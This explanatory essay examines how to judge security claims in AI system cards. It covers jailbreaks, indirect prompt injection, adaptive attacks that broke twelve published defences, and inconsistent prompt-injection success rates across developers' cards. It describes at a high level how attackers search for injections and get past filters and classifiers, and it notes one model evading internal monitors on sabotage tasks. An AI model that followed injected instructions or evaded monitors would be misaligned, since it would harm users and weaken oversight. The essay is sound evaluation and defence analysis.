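# How to tell real security work from security theatre in AI system cards

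## What system cards claim about security, and what would make a claim empty

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model. It describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it, which risks the developer found and what safeguards it added. The largest developers now also use these cards to make security claims, saying that outsiders will find it hard to trick the model, misuse it or steal it. Some of the work behind those claims makes a model harder to exploit and some mainly shows effort, but it can be hard to tell which is which from the card.

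### From a two-page form to a 300-page book

The format began with *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which proposed that developers attach "short (one to two page) records" to the models they release. Mitchell and colleagues were worried about fairness, because commercial face recognition systems had failed on darker-skinned women and people discovered this only once the systems were in use. They asked developers to break down accuracy by groups such as age, sex and skin type, and filled in two example cards, for a smile detector and a classifier of toxic comments. The cards have nine headings, including intended use, training data and ethical considerations, but none concerns attackers.

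Model cards became so common that *What's documented in AI?* (2024) could analyse 32,000 of them. But a model is usually only one part of a product. When Meta introduced its own system cards in February 2022, it noted that the same image classifier does different jobs in a system that flags harmful posts and in one that recommends posts. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, likewise distinguishes model cards, which cover single models, from system cards, which cover the whole system. OpenAI told the agency that outsiders could reasonably expect information on usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as well. The University of Göttingen's *AI Documentation Frameworks Compared* traces one academic version of the system card to 2022 and credits vendors' reports, such as OpenAI's for GPT-4, with making the label popular.

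No one enforces a distinction between "system card" and "model card". xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) calls itself "this model card" in its introduction. Google DeepMind still uses the older name, "model card". Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) promises "essential information" on limitations, mitigations and safety performance, and the company puts the full results in separate safety reports.

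System cards have also grown longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 210 pages, and the card for their predecessors, three months earlier, ran to 319. Length is a poor guide to how much a card offers on security. Judging by the shorter card's table of contents, the sections on attempts to break the safeguards and on prompt injection take up about 13 pages, while capability benchmarks take up 40. Developers also revise cards after publication, so anyone checking a claim needs to know which version it comes from. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a list of corrections dated two days after the card itself, and OpenAI amended its card for GPT-6 Astra on three separate dates in the first month.

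For most AI agents, meaning models that act through software tools, developers publish nothing comparable. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covered 30 deployed agents and found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information on third-party testing for 23. Only four had their own system card. Large developers have also been late. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. At a summit in Seoul the year before, the company had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and the outcomes of its risk assessments. Google said it had tested the model before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming". Developers now have legal duties related to some of these promises. Anthropic lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the regimes it has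 to satisfy.

What goes into a card still depends heavily on the developer. NTIA gave the example of Meta, which broke down LLaMA's training data by source but for LLaMA 2 disclosed only a "new mix" of publicly available data. The agency complained that such differences make it hard to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns". The same difficulty applies to all the security information in the cards.

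### Three threats and the layers against them

The security claims in system cards address three threats. One is the jailbreak, in which the model's own user words a request so that the model gives help it should refuse. A universal jailbreak is more serious because it works on most harmful requests in a domain without being redesigned for each one.

Indirect prompt injection comes from someone other than the user. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the rest to a stranger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also uses the term "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override the instructions of whoever deployed the model, which is much closer to a jailbreak. The victim of an indirect injection is the user, who did nothing wrong and may never see the injected text.

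The third threat is theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A thief can run the model on private hardware, where the developer can't filter requests, log use or ban accounts, and can retrain it to stop refusing. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers the security of weights as well as misuse because, according to ConductAtlas's summary of the framework, whoever takes the weights can remove most of the safeguards.

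Developers stack several safeguards against misuse. First, they limit who may use which version of a model. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but the public gets Fable, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos, which has looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. Next, classifiers (smaller models trained to recognise dangerous content) can screen requests and responses. The main model may also decline a request on its own because it has had refusal training. Developers also monitor for suspicious patterns across many exchanges and suspend or ban the accounts behind them. OpenAI described much the same stack before it released Astra: training to refuse harmful cyber requests, further protections against misuse, monitoring that can halt unauthorised activity, and narrower access to the most advanced cyber capabilities.

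A number in a card may describe one of these layers or all of them together. OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks with the production classifiers switched off, and said that the results measure "one layer of robustness". A poor score on that test would therefore understate how well the product resists attack, and a good score would not show whether the classifiers work. Anthropic set Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers with a wide margin and acknowledges that they will block some harmless work. On whether the layers together are enough, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gave the expert assessment that technical safeguards reduce specific vulnerabilities, but that their overall effectiveness "remains uncertain".

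The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks, or of attacked scenarios, that succeed. OpenAI often reports the complement, the share that the model withstands. Either figure means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 14% chance of working at least once in 15 attempts, and a 63% chance in 100. Real attempts are not independent. In some scenarios, every attack in a set may fail, which lowers the true probability, while an attacker who learns from failures raises it.

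That last point separates static from adaptive attacks. A static test uses attacks fixed beforehand, such as the prompts in OpenAI's static test of Astra, which attacker models wrote to get past GPT models. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the defence responds and changes its attack. OpenAI's version lets the attacker adjust over several turns, and counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, and they show whether known weaknesses are still fixed. They show little about an attacker who has studied the new defence, so researchers have retested published academic defences with adaptive attacks.

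### Where the charge of theatre comes from

The security writer Bruce Schneier coined the phrase "security theater" in his 2003 book *Beyond Fear*. *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) defines it as measures that make people feel more secure without improving their security. Its examples include office building guards who check that visitors have photo ID, though nobody has explained what that proves, and National Guard troops who carried unloaded guns in American airports after the September 2001 attacks.

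Besides being wasteful, Schneier argues, screening shoes and confiscating liquids defends against the last plot, and an attacker can easily switch to another tactic. The measures he thinks do work, such as intelligence and ordinary police investigation, are largely invisible. A measure's visibility may therefore not show how well it works, yet a document written for the public tends to emphasise the visible ones.

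In the subtitle of *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked whether red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker, was a "silver bullet or security theater". By then, a US executive order on AI had mentioned red-teaming eight times without specifying who should do it, with what resources, or what should happen to the findings.

The researchers, all at Carnegie Mellon University, examined six exercises they found in public reports and news stories: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's on Claude 1 and Claude 2, and a public event at the hacker convention DEF CON. They also surveyed 104 research papers, sorting them by type of risk and method of attack, and checked their conclusions against public comments to the US standards agency NIST.

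They found that the purpose of the testing was often vague. Most exercises looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. This broad brief was meant to produce varied attacks, but testers with little time often kept returning to whatever was easiest to elicit. Developers used the same word for tasks that took crowdworkers 30 to 50 minutes and for testing that, in two of the cases, went on for six or seven months before release. The research papers varied as much. Some assumed an attacker who can only type prompts, and others assumed one who can poison the training data. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt solely with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and only 19 dealt solely with harms that nearly everyone would rule out, such as leaks of private data.

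The developers or organisers in the six cases reported little about their methods and results. Three shared specific examples of what had gone wrong, and only one of those three released the full set of 38,961 attacks. None gave complete costs, so outsiders could not judge how much effort was behind a clean result.

The consequences of red-teaming were hardest to see. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Developers mentioned fixes but often gave no specifics, and they had no common standard for showing that a fix had worked. Most of the vulnerabilities that outside researchers reported persisted. Feffer and colleagues note one exception, an attack that made ChatGPT reveal training data. OpenAI acted on it only after the researchers who found it published their work, 90 days after they first warned the company. Feffer and colleagues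 wrote that red-teaming risks becoming an "approval-stamping process".

I think most readers of the full study would find this less damning than the subtitle suggests, and the study is careful on this point.

They say that using red-teaming as a catch-all answer to regulators "verges on security theater", but they do not criticise the testing itself. They credit it with exposing, in every case, harmful behaviour that more systematic methods had missed. They also concede that companies may do effective work behind closed doors. Six cases found by searching the news are not a representative sample. The fact that no exercise stopped a release also proves little alone, since a developer can find a flaw, fix it and ship. But in 2024 a reader usually could not tell whether the developer had fixed a flaw or done nothing about it.

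Some of this has changed. OpenAI's Astra card gives the number of attempts behind its headline figures, and half the prompts in its static jailbreak tests come from an attacker model that the company kept out of training. Feffer and colleagues had asked for at least four disclosures: the resources a test consumed, whether it met goals set in advance, what the developer changed as a result, and what other evaluations the model went through. These are still reasonable to look for, but the list gives readers no way to weigh them.

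### A test for empty claims

In *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security*, Schneier (2008) argues that society will learn fairly soon whether a new burglar alarm works, because burglaries are common and police count them. But if someone sells a national antiterrorism system, and there were no attacks before it and none after, nobody can tell whether it works, because a year without attacks is about what one would expect either way.

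The same reasoning applies to a sentence in a system card. A statement is evidence of security to the degree that it would be less likely had the mitigation failed. In symbols, the quantity that matters is the likelihood ratio:

P(statement | mitigation works) ÷ P(statement | mitigation failed)

By Bayes' rule, a reader multiplies the prior odds that the mitigation works by this ratio to get the new odds. A ratio near 1 barely changes the odds. The figures below are invented to illustrate the test.

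| Statement in the card (invented figures) | Probability if the mitigation works | Probability if it failed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We did thousands of hours of red-teaming" | 0.95 | 0.90 | about 1.06 |
| A competent outsider attacked it and failed | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 |
| A novice with one afternoon attacked it and failed | 0.95 | 0.80 | about 1.2 |
| One outsider failed, out of five whom the developer hired without mentioning the others | 0.9997 | 0.41 | about 2.4 |

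A reader who starts out 50% confident that the defence works should rise only to about 51% on learning of the thousands of hours, because a company with a broken defence would also have put in the hours and reported them. On learning that the competent outsider failed, the reader should rise to 89%.

The novice's failure is weak evidence because novices also fail against weak defences. The card should therefore state the tester's skill, time and access, which a reader needs to estimate the second column. The last row shows the effect of selective reporting. If five competent outsiders work independently and each has a 10% chance of failing against a broken defence, the probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. A developer who reports only that failure is telling the truth, but the selection cuts the ratio from 8 to 2.4. Committing in advance to publish the result, whatever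 it is, would reverse most of that loss.

Nobody can measure these probabilities for a real card, and sensible readers could disagree widely about them. The test is still useful because it makes readers consider what the developer would have written if the defence had failed. For example, Anthropic states that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. It could have written the same sentence if it had barely looked, so the claim's strength depends on the internal and external attacks behind it. Anthropic also discloses that it ran most of the card's evaluations in-house. This makes the outside testing more valuable to a reader than its share of the pages suggests, though it doesn't make the claim false.

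### Badly documented, partial, or empty

A ratio near 1 means that a statement provides little evidence about the defence behind it, which may still be excellent. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card, its assurance that it had done pre-release testing gave outsiders almost no evidence, though the testing may have been thorough. Labs can also have good reasons to publish few details, since a full account of how a classifier fails would help attackers. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* describes an intermediate case, in which a card is candid and detailed but the reader still cannot trace the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, and from there to the mitigation and the remaining risk. When a mitigation is real but badly documented, the right response is to ask for better evidence and stay near one's prior until it arrives.

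Partial mitigations are called theatre even more often, and usually deserve it less. Schneier himself insists that absolute security does not exist and that every measure is a trade-off. A classifier that skilled attackers can beat in a week may still stop everyone who would have given up after an hour. OpenAI reports that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instruct it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. A developer putting on a show would have had good reason to leave out this admission that the safeguard is partial. The charge of theatre is harder to dismiss when attackers can bypass a safeguard without extra effort, as with the shoe screening. A filter that blocks one phrasing of a dangerous request but lets any rewording through does not make the attack harder, however honestly the developer describes it. The test is whether a measure makes an attack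 harder, more expensive or less damaging, and a success rate below 100% does not settle that by itself.

None of this requires anyone to lie. The politicians Schneier describes act because frightened people want something done. A company's red team can work hard and in good faith, and a colleague can report its hours accurately, but readers may still learn nothing from the resulting sentence about whether the defence held. Feffer and colleagues add that internal teams may never recommend blocking a release, because they have a conflict of interest.

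Schneier came to see some good in security theatre. *In praise of security theater* (Braverman, 2007) quotes him on bracelets meant to prevent infant abductions. Their real benefit can be calculated from abduction rates and the bracelets' effect on them, separately from how safe parents feel. When people feel less safe than the facts warrant, reassurance can lead them to better decisions. But *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, an account of a talk he gave, reports an audience member's objection that if the real danger then grows, people will still feel safe and underestimate it. That objection seems to me the stronger consideration for AI models, because their capabilities change with every release.

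## Twelve published defences retested by attackers who adapted

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reports attacks on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attackers who could study a defence and adapt to it succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

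Nine of the fourteen researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the paper later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, an academic security conference. Almost all fourteen were outsiders to the defences they attacked, but one target was a Google product, and one researcher, Chawin Sitawarin, had helped write another of the defences they broke.

### The defences and their attackers

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks outside text so the model can tell it from instructions, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, and RPO adds protective wording that its developers found by optimisation. Three more retrain the model. Circuit Breakers trains it to resist jailbreaks, while StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train it to resist injected instructions. Four are classifiers used as filters: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model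 Armor.

Data Sentinel and MELON both depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspect text, and flags the text as hostile if the model doesn't repeat the word. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the outside text rather than the user's request.

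All the attackers repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results, and kept and revised the most promising attempts. The researchers automated this in three ways. Gradient attacks calculate how changes to the input would affect the model's output, which requires access to the model's internals. For the reinforcement learning attack, the researchers gave an attacker model the method section of the paper on the defence, then trained it by trial and error in 32 sessions of five attempts for each case. In the search attack, one language model rewrote earlier attempts and another rated them from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries per scenario.

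The remaining attackers were people competing for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody told them whether a defence was running.

Eight of the defences faced the search attack and the human competitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work in which an email, calendar entry or other tool result contains the attacker's instruction. The software checks whether the agent carried out that instruction, so deciding whether an attack succeeded requires little judgement. The other four faced reinforcement learning attacks on the kinds of test their developers had used, and RPO also faced gradient attacks.

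### How the defences fared

The table shows the search attack's results on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the Meta-SecAlign row, where the defence is a retrained Llama model. The figures in the static column come from the researchers' own run of the benchmark's standard attack template, so they can differ from those a defence's developers first reported.

| Defence | Type | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed |
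|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
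| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against the defence it introduces, compared with 96% in the retest. Of the defences tested on other benchmarks, StruQ failed in every case, and Circuit Breakers let through 100% of attacks on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost nothing, but the trained attacker got past it every time. The search attack succeeded against MELON on a Llama model 76% of the time with no information that MELON was in place, and 95% of the time with full details of how it worked.

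PIGuard held up best, but an agent protected by it completed only 39% of users' tasks, down from 74%. The other partial exception was OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, on which the search attack succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would have broken GPT-5 Mini as well, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

They also left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside text. The structure of these designs would have blocked most of the attacks. Such designs suit only some tasks and make agents less useful, but without them the twelve defences do not represent every approach to the problem. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar contrast. An adaptive attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect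 itself, but a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user saw it, leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. Checking an answer for a secret is much easier than judging whether an email is honest, so the filter's record does not show that code can stop prompt injection in general.

Humans and the search attack were both tested on the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each scenario, while the search attack succeeded on 69% with its 800 queries. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of them might attempt a scenario that the search attacked once. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best had a 75% success rate, and the other two did worse than the search attack.

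The contest also shows how much a success rate depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. In the challenge using MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro in thinking mode, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without it. Yet at least one submission succeeded in every challenge. A developer could truthfully report the MELON result as 0.4% of attempts or as one scenario broken out of one.

### Why a fixed test flatters a defence

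Write *s*(*a*) = 1 if attack *a* succeeds and 0 if it fails. A static test and an adaptive test then measure different quantities:

static rate = average of *s*(*a*) over a fixed list of attacks

adaptive result = maximum of *s*(*a*) over all the attacks that the attacker can find within a budget

A defence can reduce the average success rate of known attacks to zero while the strongest possible attack still succeeds every time. This outcome is likely, because developers train or tune a defence on known attacks and stop when it blocks them. Those attacks are then the least likely to reveal the weaknesses that remain.

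GPT-5 Mini is the clearest example. The static template succeeded 0% of the time with no defence and with each of the seven add-on defences in the table. A useless filter added to this model would have produced the same static test result as a perfect one, so the likelihood ratio of "0% attack success" would have been exactly 1. The adaptive attack revealed differences, succeeding 75% of the time against the bare model, 47% with Spotlighting and 81% with Protect AI's detector.

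A broken defence can even get a good static score if attack success rate is the only measure. Chen and colleagues found that SecAlign, an earlier training method, always placed its practice injections at the end of the outside data. A model trained this way learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which was often the user's own request. In one version of their experiment, this model blocked all of AgentDojo's attacks but completed only 15.5% of the users' tasks. When they varied the position of the injections in training, the model completed 84.5% of tasks and let through 1.9% of attacks.

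The choice of attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, even without any tuning. *MELON* (2025) tests its defence against four popular attacks and omits some specialised ones, which it describes as ineffective or unrealistic. That was a reasonable way to choose among existing attacks, but none of the four was designed to defeat MELON.

A later paper, *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), separates the effect of adapting from the effect of trying more often. Three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacked one another and themselves in 945 battles across 21 scenarios. The attacker kept a record of its earlier attempts and the defender's replies, while the defender had no record of previous attempts.

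| Defender | Attacks that succeed in round 1 | Attacks that succeed within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The attacker's success rate was still rising when the battles stopped at round 15. On three of the scenarios, the researchers removed the attacker's memory but still allowed it 15 attempts. It won none of 36 battles, compared with 13 of 36 with memory. A card that reports 15 tries by an attacker that is fixed or without memory therefore doesn't show what a patient human would do. The samples are small, with five battles for most combinations, and the models had no real tools to misuse, but the difference between the two kinds of attacker is too large to put down to chance.

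### From research defences to shipped products

The 90% figure does not apply to the products in system cards. Most of the twelve were research defences, with Google's commercial product Model Armor the main exception. The team tested them one at a time, on models that developers have since replaced, and some of the filters were very small by current standards. The attackers could send hundreds of queries without anyone noticing or closing their accounts. The search attack also received the filters' confidence scores, which a real product would normally hide. A product with several classifiers, monitoring and account bans might do much better, and government testers have since attacked some of those products directly.

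Newer models have improved. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026 the old static benchmarks were too easy to be informative about frontier models. Attacks carried over from a large public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The Google DeepMind team then built a stronger attacker from sixteen AI agents that shared notes and could make 320 attempts in total. They switched off Gemini's external defences and tested only whether an injection could make the model take some irrelevant action, usually a harmless one.

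Three smaller Gemini models ran the attack on Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model in the study, and failed in all 100 scenarios within 150 attempts. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within the full 320. A system card could therefore accurately report either "no successful attacks in 150 adaptive attempts" or "one scenario in three broken". Readers learn little from the word "adaptive" unless the developer also names the attacker and the number of attempts allowed.

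The same study includes a small test with the external defences switched on. A swarm running on an open-weight model attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash, as customers get it through Google's cloud service, and succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios with 25 queries. That is far below the rates in the main experiment, but the scenarios, the attacker's goals and the budget were all different, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop the extra layers caused. Adding layers does not guarantee much by itself. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) attacked a model that combined Circuit Breakers with a separate detector, and did considerably better than earlier methods without tailoring their attack to either defence.

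Monitoring and bans matter more for jailbreaks than for indirect prompt injection. A jailbreaker has to send each failed attempt through the developer's service, where it may trigger a ban. Someone planning an indirect injection can practise on their own copy of the agent and expose the victim only to attacks that worked. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful sequences of inputs against new sessions of the same model, 67% worked again, which is some evidence that this approach would succeed. Only 12% worked against a different model, which is another reason to be wary of a card whose test attacks come from older or rival models.

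They also found that defenders benefit from memory. In a separate test on three scenarios, a defender that remembered earlier rounds lost 17 of 54 battles, while one that started fresh each time lost 31. This supports the idea that developers can make attacks harder by linking suspicious attempts, although remembering one conversation is much simpler than spotting one person behind many accounts.

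However many layers of defence a product has, readers of developers' prompt-injection tables still need to know the attacker's strength, knowledge and feedback, as well as the number of attempts.

### What defenders reply

One reply to these results is that an attacker with enough computing power may eventually break anything, so a success rate means little unless we know how much computation the attack used. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) therefore counts the computation used in each step of an attack, including by the attacker's own model and the judge that scores the result. This is a good idea, but it does not make the twelve defences look secure, because few serious attackers would struggle to run the number of queries needed. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search needed between 14 and 46 queries, and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

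Others defend the static test as realistic for some threats, since many people who plant instructions on web pages will never see how a particular agent responds. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a newer training defence, claims robustness only against attacks written without reference to the defended model, and calls adaptive robustness "a distinct question". Its developers did try an adaptive attack, but it never got enough feedback to improve, and they did not count its failure as evidence for their defence. A developer who reports zero successful adaptive attacks should show that the same attacker can succeed against an easier target, such as the model with its defence removed. Nasr and colleagues did this, and the search succeeded against undefended Gemini in every scenario.

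Defences can still fail when the attacker has realistic limits. *AutoDojo* (2026) gave its attacker a small number of queries and no feedback except whether each attempt had succeeded, which an attacker could often learn from a deployed agent. Its attacks still succeeded more often than static ones against many defences. The defences worked best when the user had specified the task precisely, and much less well when the user let the agent decide what to do based on outside content.

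The strongest reply is that a defence can be useful without being unbreakable. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is pessimistic about the field, but lists among the alternatives to its own position the view that complex systems with merely probabilistic protection may be secure enough. Nasr and colleagues themselves call detectors "useful-but-limited" in effect, since they stop unsophisticated attacks. PIGuard more than tripled the median number of queries, from 13 to 46, and stopped the search entirely in 29% of scenarios. It was not theatre by the standard of making an attack harder. Spotlighting is much closer to theatre by that standard, since it raised the median on the same model only from 13 to 14.

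The value of making attacks harder depends on what one successful attack can do. A filter that stops most spam-like injections may be very useful for an agent that summarises newsletters, but it provides little reassurance if the agent can also empty a bank account. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published three weeks after the retest, assumes that injections will sometimes succeed. Until models can reliably detect and refuse them, it allows an agent at most two of three powers in a session: reading untrusted input, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. Developers can follow this rule, and outsiders can check it, without knowing the attack success rate.

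## Prompt-injection figures from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta

A stranger can use hidden instructions to hijack an AI agent that reads email or uses a browser. The developer's system card is often the only first-hand evidence of how large that risk is. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all published on this risk, but they measured different things. The technology news site VentureBeat compared their disclosures in 2026 and found that no two matched.

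Figures from a single developer can be just as hard to reconcile as figures from different ones. In two system cards published less than six weeks apart, Anthropic reports attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 from 0% to 91%. The reasons for that spread also explain most of the difficulty of comparing figures across companies.

### One model, from 0% to 91%

The figures below come from Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5 and its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. In every row the model could reason before acting, a setting Anthropic calls "thinking". The attacker had 10 tries at each browser scenario and 200 at each of the others.

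| Test of Opus 5 | Card | Injection safeguards | Attempts that succeed | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | July | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Browser | July | None | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Graphical desktop | July | None | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Coding, older attacker | July | Probes | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Coding, older attacker | July | None | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
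| Coding, older attacker | September | None | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | September | Probes | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | September | None | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |

Probes check what a tool returns, such as a web page or file, and flag text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both.

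The attacker accounts for most of the spread. In the coding and desktop tests, the attacker is Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan. For coding, Gray Swan trains Shade on the 40 test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the new one. Anthropic counts this as an adaptive test, although Shade has adapted only to older models. For the September card, Gray Swan trained a new version for longer and on more varied attacks, and the success rate against an unprotected Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. Both figures are in the same card and are for the same model, so the lower one mainly reflected the limits of the older attacker.

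Anthropic regards the new version of Shade as a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to do as well. Shade can refine its attacks on the same scenarios used to score it, and it isn't banned for repeated failures. These are fair reasons not to read 91% as the everyday risk, since a real attacker seldom knows what a user will ask the agent to do. They are weaker reasons to trust the older figures, because the stronger version also reversed the ranking of the two models. The older Shade had a success rate of 2.68% against Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1, while the stronger version's rates were 90.93% and 56.87%. Tests with a weak attacker may therefore mislead readers even about which of two models is harder to hijack.

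I still count the 91% in Anthropic's favour. A company that cared mainly about appearances would have had little reason to publish it, and even less reason to make the new attacker its main coding benchmark for future cards, as Anthropic has done.

The zero in the browser row comes from an easier test than its original label suggested. In July, Anthropic called the test an "internal adaptive evaluation". In September, it dropped the word "adaptive" and explained that it had taken the attacks from tests on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then run them on newer ones. The September set has 110 environments rather than 129, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it built both sets the same way. If it did, nobody had revised the July attacks to beat Opus 5 or auto mode.

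However, the same attacks hijacked another model, Mythos 5, in 71 of the 129 environments without safeguards and in none with auto mode. This is good evidence that auto mode stops strong attacks written without knowledge of it, though the table doesn't show how many legitimate actions auto mode also stops.

Mythos 5 also shows that results in one setting, or surface, are a poor guide to results in another. In the summary of the model's card, Anthropic highlighted the best result yet on one of Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmarks. In the July tests without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 0.45% of the time in coding and 0.82% on a graphical desktop, but 29.7% of the time in a browser. VentureBeat reported a browser rate of 5.9% for its predecessor, Mythos Preview, apparently in the same 129 environments. A customer who relied on the benchmark would have missed this roughly fivefold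 increase.

Earlier models had similar gaps. VentureBeat reported that attackers never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment, even with 200 attempts. On a graphical desktop, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

### Which safeguards the customer gets

VentureBeat reports that prompt injections in the browser succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The first rate is about sixty times the second, so it matters which one applies to a given customer.

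The lower figure applies to Anthropic's own products, the Chrome extension and the desktop agent Cowork. VentureBeat reported that companies building their own agents through Anthropic's programming interface (API) get the model without those safeguards, and advised buyers to have the vendor confirm in writing which figure covers their integration. Such a company would do better to plan around the 31.5%, though even that figure comes from tests inside Anthropic's software, with Anthropic's instructions to the model.

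Anthropic's published figures also don't cover some of its own users' setups. Cowork always runs the probes, but Anthropic reported browser results only with both the probes and auto mode or with neither, so there is no browser figure for people who use Cowork with auto mode off. The coding tables include the probes but not auto mode, which is now the default in Anthropic's coding tool, so many coding users are probably better protected than the tables suggest.

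The safeguards change too, and the May figure of 0.5% for Opus 4.8 was out of date within two months. In the July card, attacks on the model with auto mode succeeded 0.08% of the time, or once in 1,290 attempts. The model and its unprotected rate of 31.5% were the same in both cards, so the improvement probably came from different safeguards.

A safeguard against misuse can make prompt injection easier. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a request to one of its newest models as possible hacking, they can pass it to the older Opus 4.8 to answer. Anthropic first included these fallbacks in its injection tests in September. In the coding test with the older Shade, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 that got a valid response, and 9.77% of the attacks on the requests it handled succeeded. No attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

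With the stronger Shade, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through it. That implies a success rate of roughly nine in ten on the diverted requests, against zero on the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered. The classifier had already diverted the requests that looked most like hacking, so the attacks that reached Fable 5.1 may have been milder. The zero therefore doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is nearly immune. Customers who pay for Fable 5.1 also get the whole system, including Opus 4.8's answers to diverted requests. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and is working on how its classifiers interact.

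Fallbacks also seem to explain why the older Shade's success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September. In the September test, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5. Sonnet 5 had no fallbacks in that test, and the success rate against it with thinking barely changed. The July rate is for Opus 5 alone, while the September rate is closer to what customers experience.

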